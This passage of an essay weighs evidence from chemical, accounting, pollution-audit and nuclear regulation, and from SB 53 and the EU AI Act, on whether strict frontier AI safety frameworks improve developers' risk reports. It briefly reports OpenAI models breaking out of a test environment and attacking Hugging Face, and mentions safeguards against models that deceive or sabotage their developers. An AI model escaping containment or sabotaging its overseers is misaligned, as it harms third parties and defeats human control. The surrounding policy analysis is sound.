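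The chance of getting caught probably also rises with the size of the lie. If each point above the threshold adds one percentage point to $p$, shading is worthwhile only for models less than 25 points over. With a threshold of 80, the company would still shade its reports on the models that score 80, 90 and 100. With a threshold of 50, it would shade its reports on those that score 50, 60 and 70 and report honestly on the three most dangerous. Both thresholds produce three bad reports, but the lower one produces them for less dangerous models. This is an argument for low thresholds, although it depends on someone being able to catch a big lie.

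The model leaves out self-deception. Someone who sincerely prefers the convenient reading isn't weighing $K$ against $pF$, and a larger penalty may only make them more attached to that reading.

### Picking the test that passes

A company that can choose among tests may not need to misreport any of them. Take a dangerous model, and a kind of test that wrongly clears such a model 20 per cent of the time. If the company runs five independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least one clears the model is

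$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

The company will therefore have a reassuring result to publish two times in three, and every number in its report can be true. If the model had to pass all five tests, the chance of wrongly clearing it would be $0.2^5$, or about 3 in 10,000. But if each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10 per cent of the time, about 41 per cent of harmless models would fail at least one.

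In practice, tests of the same ability tend to share flaws, so 67 per cent is too high for five tests. But a developer also chooses the prompts, the number of attempts and how to average them, so it usually has more than five ways to get a result. This can matter even if nobody cheats, because staff may look harder for faults in tests with worrying results than in tests with reassuring ones. Similarly, Anthropic followed up on its employee survey only with the people who gave worrying answers.

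A reader who knew that four of the company's five tests flagged the model would hardly be reassured by the fifth. So the remedy is again for the company to disclose which tests it ran, preferably with a rule it set beforehand for combining their results.

### Responsible Care

In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association introduced Responsible Care, a demanding code that every member had to adopt but that nobody was given the job of enforcing. The association was responding to public distrust of the whole industry after disasters such as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

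The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They required activities but not results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a copy signed by the chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies didn't need outside verification, and at the time of the first large study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

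*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used data on the toxic emissions that American factories have to report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and products.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. In the simpler analyses, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it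 up.

They suggest that the code worked as a "smoke screen". Before it existed, companies responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Afterwards, every member could point to the same programme, and a careless one could use it as a kind of insurance, by showing after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. Safety frameworks could have the same effect if readers gave developers credit for having one without checking its contents.

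The study has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture. Members may also have measured their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990. King and Lenox consider whether the programme helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups would miss part of the benefit.

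Cunningham (1994) reached a similar diagnosis in *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study that identified collective action problems in Responsible Care. Each company benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it pays for any improvement, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

By 2002 the industry said the criticism was out of date. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme. If these accounts are right, the industry came to accept that the code needed outside checks. But King and Lenox measured pollution, not the quality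 of members' self-assessments, so their study is only indirect evidence of whether strict standards improve reports.

### New accounting rules, with and without enforcement

Accounting allows a more direct test. In the 2000s many countries required listed companies to adopt International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules, and some changed how they enforced reporting at the same time. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, used this difference to separate the effect of the standards from that of enforcement. They collected data on 56 countries from 2001 to 2009 and asked regulators, accountants and academics when each country had made substantive changes to enforcement, such as creating a supervisory agency or starting to review companies' reports proactively.

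They measured liquidity, which is how cheaply investors can trade a company's shares. The gap between the buying and selling prices widens if investors suspect that someone else knows more about a company than is in its reports, so better reports should narrow the gap.

| Group | Accounting standards | Enforcement | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, UK | Switched to IFRS | Changed at about the same time | Up 18 to 23% |
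| Other IFRS countries without an enforcement change, including those with strong legal systems | Switched to IFRS | No substantive change | Little evidence of a gain |
| Companies already using IFRS by choice, in European countries that changed enforcement | Little or no change | Changed | Up |
| Companies already using IFRS by choice, in other countries | Little or no change | No substantive change | No similar gain |
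| Japan | Not IFRS | Changed in 2005 | Up |

Christensen and colleagues concluded that the new standards were unlikely to be an important cause of the gains. The companies that already used IFRS are especially informative because their accounting rules hardly changed, yet they still gained where enforcement changed.

*Disentangling Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, a discussion in the same journal issue, is the main challenge to this interpretation. It argues that the same results show standards and enforcement are both necessary and both help, with the largest gains coming from the combination. Japan is evidence against the claim that a country needs IFRS in particular. But Japan already had a developed set of standards, so its case doesn't show that enforcement works with poor ones, and Christensen and colleagues accept that good standards may be a precondition.

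No one assigned enforcement to countries at random, either. Governments that strengthened it may also have changed other things, such as the rules for auditors, and Christensen and colleagues say these changes could explain part of the effect. Leuz (2015) later warned in a lecture that researchers generally cannot attribute the findings of IFRS studies to the standards themselves. His warning is mostly about crediting the standards, but the link between enforcement and liquidity is open to the same kind of doubt.

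Neither side thinks that stricter standards achieve much by themselves. For AI developers, the closest equivalent is a more demanding framework with no new party checking compliance (second row of the table). Those countries already had courts and securities regulators, so the standards had more support than a voluntary framework usually has.

### Profits just above zero

Even companies with auditors and regulators seem to slant their reports when their results are close to a threshold that matters to them. Investors treat a small loss as much worse than a small profit, although the difference may be only a few thousand dollars. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They also found unusually few small declines in earnings from the year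 before. If nobody adjusted the figures, one would expect about as many companies just below zero as just above.

A company can turn a small loss into a small profit without lying, for instance by assuming that slightly more of its customers will pay their bills. A developer has similar freedom when it decides how many attempts to count or what "significant" means.

Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the pattern comes largely from how researchers handle the data. To compare large and small companies, researchers often divide earnings by the company's share price or market value. Investors value loss-making companies less, so the division makes small losses look bigger. That could leave a gap just below zero even if no company had adjusted its earnings.

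The argument continued for years, with Burgstahler and Chuk (2014) defending the original interpretation. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* examined the part of earnings that managers can't easily influence and found no jump at zero. This supports Burgstahler and Dichev, since a jump caused by scaling should have appeared there too. The dispute has probably reduced how much of the gap we can safely attribute to managers, but it hasn't explained the gap away.

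Nobody can run this test on AI developers yet, because it needs thousands of reports with comparable scores and a shared threshold. Only a few dozen reports exist, each with its own thresholds. Claude Opus 4's uplift result fell just short of Anthropic's threshold, but that doesn't suggest that anyone adjusted the figure, since an honest company would also get close results sometimes.

### Who pays the auditor

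The best causal evidence comes from the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, its most polluting plants needed a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. The rules were strict on paper. Audit firms needed qualified teams, which the regulator recertified every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Firms could lose their licences for filing false reports, and plants that filed no report could lose their water and electricity.

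But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them, much as Crawford and Sobel would have predicted for claims that nobody checks.

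Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. These plants no longer chose their auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors were also paid more.

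Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know the plants might be rechecked. The table shows the share of readings for dust in boiler smoke that fell just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it).

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

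Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of dust readings were above the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of cases, and the new system reduced this by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

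The cluster of readings below the limit has no innocent explanation, unlike earnings just above zero, because the engineers had a second measurement. Nor did unravelling occur. The engineers found more very clean readings than the auditors had reported, so some plants with excellent results never showed them to the regulator. Proper measurement would have cost money, and the regulator had little reason to reward excellent results because it distrusted every report.

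Duflo and colleagues made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor who expected rechecks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The new system didn't end false reporting in Gujarat, as the gap between 39 and 14 per cent shows.

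The problem also occurs where institutions are strong. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. When their study came out in 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

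In the earlier model's terms, Gujarat already had a large $F$ but almost no $p$. The experiment raised $p$ and removed the auditor's reason to please the plant. It may have worked partly because the regulator was willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of roughly one plant in ten. If nobody had acted on the audits, making them honest might have improved the reports without changing the pollution.

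METR takes no payment for its reviews of AI developers, but it still depends on the developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Self-policing with inspectors nearby

Where self-regulation seems to have worked, a regulator was usually watching. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had formally committed to look for their own violations and report them to the government, and the study examined which of these went on to comply better.

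Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they already had a poor record. These findings fit the simple model, because inspections raise $p$. But facilities were also more likely to keep a commitment they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions. This may be because managers who volunteer are more likely to believe in the programme than those who sign under pressure. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of people's willingness to do the right thing but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

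The facilities chose whether to commit, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it still casts some doubt on the idea that more punishment is always better. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, which also suggests that regular checking may help even without a severe penalty.

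The best-known success of industry self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It assesses its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox summarise, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

Rees also explained why the institute had more success than Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission stood behind the institute as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice given its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then make its own inspection. In one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. Members knew that a bad assessment from their colleagues could lead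 to federal action as well as embarrassment.

Rees's account is a case study with no comparison group of American operators without such an institute. The commission's own rules also became stricter after the accident, so nobody can say exactly how much the institute contributed. The institute is also a better example of improving safety than of informing the public. If it went to the regulator with its findings only twice, it presumably kept most of them within the industry, and frankness among members may have depended on that. AI developers could imitate the institute successfully and still publish poor model reports.

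### What carries over to AI developers

A few companies build the most capable models, which makes them more like nuclear operators than like 1,500 chemical firms. They can monitor each other, and an outside body could examine all of them in detail. They also share a reputation, since a disaster at one could lead to regulation of them all. But nuclear operators had little to gain from a rival's delay, whereas an AI developer that pauses may lose customers and staff to a competitor within months. $K$ is therefore likely to be larger for AI developers, and they have more reason to watch each other with suspicion than to help each other improve.

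A shared reputation can also give an industry the wrong incentive. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish lose their fish, but chemical companies were mainly protecting their reputation, which an association can do by improving public perception instead of reducing pollution. A company whose main worry is public trust in AI faces the same temptation.

Measurement is a bigger difference. The engineers in Gujarat could recheck the auditors' readings at the same chimney with the same equipment, and the dust limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for everyone. Someone rechecking whether an AI model gives novices "meaningful" help could get the same scores and still reach a different finding. Rechecks should work best for benchmark results and demonstrations of hacking, and worst for the AI research threshold.

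AI models are easier to recheck than factories in one respect. A factory's smoke varies from day to day, so people can dispute whether a reading was wrong or conditions had changed. A developer can store the exact model version it tested, along with the prompts and software, so another team can repeat the test months later. Most of the difference between the two teams' scores would then come from how they ran the test.

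King and Lenox could also compare promises with outcomes, because American factories had to report their emissions every year. They doubted that anyone could do a similar study in many other industries. AI frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, so years without one would not show that the reports were accurate. An outsider usually has to examine the tests to catch a false finding.

The speed of AI development weakens every kind of penalty. Christensen and colleagues had nine years of data, and the Gujarat experiment ran for two years at plants that mostly stayed open and kept the same limits. AI developers release new models every few months and often revise their thresholds. By the time someone disproves a report, the company may have replaced the model twice and kept whatever lead the false finding gave it. A recheck would have more effect if the company had to wait for it before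 release, or if a false report on one model made it harder to release the next.

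## Comparisons between companies, and before and after reporting became a legal duty

Plants in Gujarat were randomly assigned to the new audit system, so Duflo and colleagues could attribute the change in the reports to that system. Nobody has run an experiment like this on AI developers. Researchers can only compare companies with each other, compare a company's reporting with its own earlier reporting, or compare reporting before and after a law.

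### What a proper test would need

A researcher testing whether strict frameworks improve reports would want several dozen developers with similar models. Half, chosen at random, would adopt a strict framework and the rest a loose one. Graders who didn't know which framework a company had would mark the reports and rerun some of the tests, to catch wrong numbers as well as missing ones. The researcher would also have to vary enforcement separately, because the accounting studies suggest that strict standards may do little without it.

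That design needs four groups, but METR counted only twelve companies with frameworks. With so few, even a perfect result can be luck. If three companies had strict frameworks and three had loose ones, the strict three would write the three best reports by chance one time in $\binom{6}{3} = 20$. Developers also read and copy each other's reports, so an improvement at one company would soon spread to the companies it was compared with.

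### Framework grades beside report grades

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the best available comparison between companies, because the same panel graded frameworks and risk assessment at the same time. This section uses the risk assessment grade to measure reporting quality, though the grade also partly reflects the quality of the testing itself. The index's information sharing category is broader and includes incident reporting and positions on regulation.

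| Company | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- | D |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The framework grades and the letter grades for risk assessment rank the companies in almost the same order. No company has a better framework grade than another but a worse letter grade for risk assessment. The rank correlation is about 0.95, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

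Most of that agreement comes from the lower half of the table. The last four companies had not published a full framework, and all four got an F for risk assessment. At the top, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got different grades for their frameworks but the same grade for risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, though it graded Anthropic's framework higher. These three companies have published the most about models near a threshold, and among them a better framework isn't associated with better risk assessment.

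The panel's general opinion of a company may also have influenced both grades. The STREAM study, which had different graders, put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google. That roughly matches the order of the framework grades, but the reports graded in the STREAM study were a year older.

Even if independent graders agreed perfectly, a link between stricter frameworks and better reports would not show that the frameworks improve the reports. Suppose the founders of the company behind Heron worry a great deal about biological weapons. They hire biosecurity specialists, who write a strict framework and, because they care about the subject, detailed reports. A rival whose founders think the danger is exaggerated has a looser framework and less detailed reports. The rival could copy the strict framework word for word and still publish poor reports. Money could produce the same pattern, since a rich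 company can afford both a policy team and an evaluation team.

### Sixteen companies and one set of promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities and to publish reports on the models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. The government created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

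In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team then discussed the rest.

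| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average was about 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The study gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.)

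All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments listed. OpenAI came first overall but lost points for not adequately reporting its models' limitations or suitable uses.

Although the companies had made nearly the same promises, their scores ranged from 13 to 83 per cent. Differences between companies evidently mattered much more than the wording of the promises, which supports the explanation that a safety-minded company produces both strict frameworks and good reports. But the companies' circumstances also differed. Some barely develop models of their own, and the first seven signed a version of the promises that covered only models more powerful than any then available.

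The scores are also rough. Many companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or images to watermark, and a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it scored zero. Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed the commitments, so the study can't show whether signing changed anything, or whether OpenAI would have scored 83 per cent anyway.

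### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Comparing a company's earlier reports with its later ones removes some of these differences. Anthropic is the obvious case because in February 2026 it dropped most of its promises to pause or withdraw models and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic's reports have since covered more topics, including automated research. But Anthropic had already published a sabotage report in 2025 and let METR review it. The new policy partly turned an existing practice into a duty, so the duty doesn't fully explain the broader coverage.

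Anthropic published cutoffs for most of its biology tests of Claude Opus 4 but relied more on judgement for the Mythos models, so findings near a threshold have become harder to check. The saturation of the old tests contributed to this, and the policy change may have as well.

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ in both late 2025 and July 2026. Of the seven other companies graded both times, four received lower overall grades in 2026 and only Meta received a higher one. The institute's panel also urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. The overall grade covers far more than reports, so it can't show whether the reports improved.

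Too much else changed at once to identify what caused any change in reporting. Anthropic loosened one kind of commitment and tightened another on the same day, less than eight weeks after a California law made some of its reporting compulsory. It then prepared to sell shares to the public, which brought a separate legal duty to disclose risks. A company for which only the reporting duty had changed would be much more informative, but there doesn't seem to be one.

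### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and has further requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' part in it.

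Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. Most developers are expected to comply through a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model.

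New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and Illinois, which also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published | Sent to the AI Office | Published |
| Incident reports | To the state's Office of Emergency Services | To the AI Office | To the state, within 72 hours |
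| False statements | Materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information | False statements in required reports |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

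None of these laws sets a capability threshold for biology, cyber or AI research; they hold each developer to the thresholds it writes for itself.

SB 53 also excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that invented a test score could therefore violate the law, but one that interpreted "meaningful" help generously probably would not. Mara and Tom, who interpreted the same trial in opposite ways, could both publish their findings legally.

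For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. In the simple model from the previous section, an honest finding cost the company $50 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it from slanting its report even if it were certain to be caught, while a $600 million fine would deter it once the chance of being caught passed about 8 per cent. This somewhat understates the pressure, because California could count several violations in one report, and a lawsuit also takes up a company's time and damages its reputation.

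Researchers who compare only public reports could miss improvements caused by the EU's method, because developers might send better reports to the AI Office but publish the same ones as before.

The US federal government has imposed no comparable duty. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to let the government test their most advanced models before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or reveal who took part.

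### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

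The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken both its framework and the law. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

OpenAI had already set out its defence in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that every model at High in cyber needed the safeguards, but OpenAI had meant to require them only when that ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, and it promised to clarify the condition in a later version.

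The model report has evidence for both sides. In OpenAI's favour, the model solved none of the long, multi-stage cyber scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular. But the US government's testing centre found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI itself said the model's cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

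OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model but conceded that this monitoring worked after the fact and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. So the dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI was required to have the safeguards.

OpenAI classified the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyber, it would have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

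The cyber result was close. OpenAI had placed the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On the test OpenAI used to measure consistency, that model scored 87 per cent and the new one scored 90 per cent, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts at each). The classification had other support, because the new model also passed 80 per cent of the scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 53 per cent for the previous model. But the small change in the consistency score may have helped decide whether a contested legal duty existed.

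Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. His reading is the more natural one, because the framework attaches the safeguards to the High level in cybersecurity, but that doesn't establish a violation. No court has decided whether a developer can rely on what it meant to write, and California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

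OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by changing the framework before the release. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new text and its reasons for the change. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that the law requires a company to do little more than choose its own plan and be honest about following it.

The argument came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston pointed out that those models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly deny that they had long-range autonomy. But they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour doesn't show what that model could do in February.

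It is also unclear how far the Preparedness Framework is legally binding. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as binding under California law. OpenAI then published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, and in July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. If California treats only the Frontier Governance Framework as OpenAI's official framework, the company could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without automatically breaking the law.

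### The enforcement record to December 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was setting up an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was also investigating xAI over sexual images made without people's consent, which SB 53 does not cover.

The Hugging Face attack, which seemed a natural first case for California's new law, fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company revealed it. OpenAI has since asked California for a stronger law.

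State officials have relied mostly on older powers.

- On 4 August a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), accuses the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition thinks OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws.
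- At the end of September Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.
- On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, and mentions none under SB 53.

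The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, so a court may examine some of the company's safety statements. But the lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI tested dangerous models, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a court will have to decide whether a threshold finding was correct.

The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask a developer to correct problems. It would normally begin by requesting information, and such requests can stay confidential, so it may be doing more than outsiders can see. Four months after its powers began, it doesn't seem to have announced a fine under these rules. No penalty under SB 53 seems to be public either, and New York's law has no enforcement record yet.

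The absence of fines is weak evidence that developers are complying, because investigations take time and the authorities are new to the subject. It also means that researchers cannot yet compare reports from before and after a developer was fined for a bad one. They can compare reporting before and after punishment became possible, but that is a much milder treatment than the one in Gujarat.

The timing of the improvements also makes it hard to credit the law. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, before SB 53 took effect. Some companies may have been preparing for the law or for the EU's rules, but many had also promised at Seoul to publish a framework by early 2025.

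### What Carnegie recommends

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), an assessment of SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, describes the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain the power to check what they say.

The paper calls the law a critical first step but argues that California still has to build much of the system for checking. The state needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and better information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed a framework must be. Until it does, developers can't know how much detail the law requires, and critics can't easily show that a framework has too little.

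The assessment covers how to make the law work but does not measure whether reports have improved. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in how the law works. The contributors did the work before they moved, so this isn't a reason to dismiss it, but it does show how few people outside such organisations know the subject well enough to advise on it.

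### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. While a framework is voluntary, a company that skips a promised trial faces only embarrassment. Once the framework is binding, the company's lawyers will probably insist that it promise a trial only "where appropriate", the wording that Heron's developer adopted earlier, because nobody could prove that the company had broken such a promise. A careful company that makes an exact promise then risks a lawsuit that a competitor with no specific promises avoids.

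In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general promise. Also in 2026, OpenAI first responded to an accusation under SB 53 by saying that its framework required less than it appeared to. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. The longer frameworks did not necessarily contain more commitments that a company could be found to have broken.

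But companies were also loosening their promises before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its commitment to define ASL-4 in March 2025, and Google DeepMind removed "2x" from its research threshold that September. Both faced EU duties from August 2025 and may have been preparing for them, though competition and experience with the tests could explain the changes just as well. Zhu found only a small rise in unannounced changes after January 2026, among a different mix of companies.

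The best reply to the argument is that an exact promise does little to restrain a company that can drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A vaguer promise may restrain the company more if a court will enforce it. A law can also require a minimum of detail, so that a framework full of phrases like "where appropriate" would itself violate the law.

California has so far made little use of that option. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators removed a provision from the final bill that would have let the attorney general write detailed rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology advises the legislature on changes to the law. Developers can therefore keep their frameworks general until legislators decide that the frameworks need more detail.

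In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a way to require detail without setting thresholds. She objects that the EU's Code largely lets developers decide which of their judgements are worth disclosing. Her main example comes from the model report on Astra, in which OpenAI counted the model's refusals to answer questions in a dangerous-capability test as successes, assuming it could have answered. This is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for the same model.

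Under her proposal, the AI Office would keep a public list of the points where such choices arise, and developers would have to state and explain each choice. Because developers would remain free to choose, an exact answer would carry less legal risk than an exact promise about future models. A company could still answer vaguely, but readers would see which questions it had avoided and could compare its answers with other developers' answers.

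### How much a few companies can show

The comparisons support the conclusion that companies without a framework also tend to publish little about dangerous capabilities, but not the stronger claim that making an existing framework stricter improves the reports. Only five of the nine companies in the index had full published frameworks. If two of those five had strict frameworks and the other three had loose ones, the strict two would have the two best reports by chance one time in ten. The comparison over time follows a single company through several changes at once. The legal comparison covers less than a year in California and four months of enforcement powers in Europe.

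The White House study covers more companies, but it compares how well they kept similar promises, so it can't show what effect a stricter promise would have had. It does show that leading developers can leave gaps in their reporting even after making a public commitment to a government. No developer seems to have paid a fine for a bad report, so it is untested whether one would have closed those gaps.

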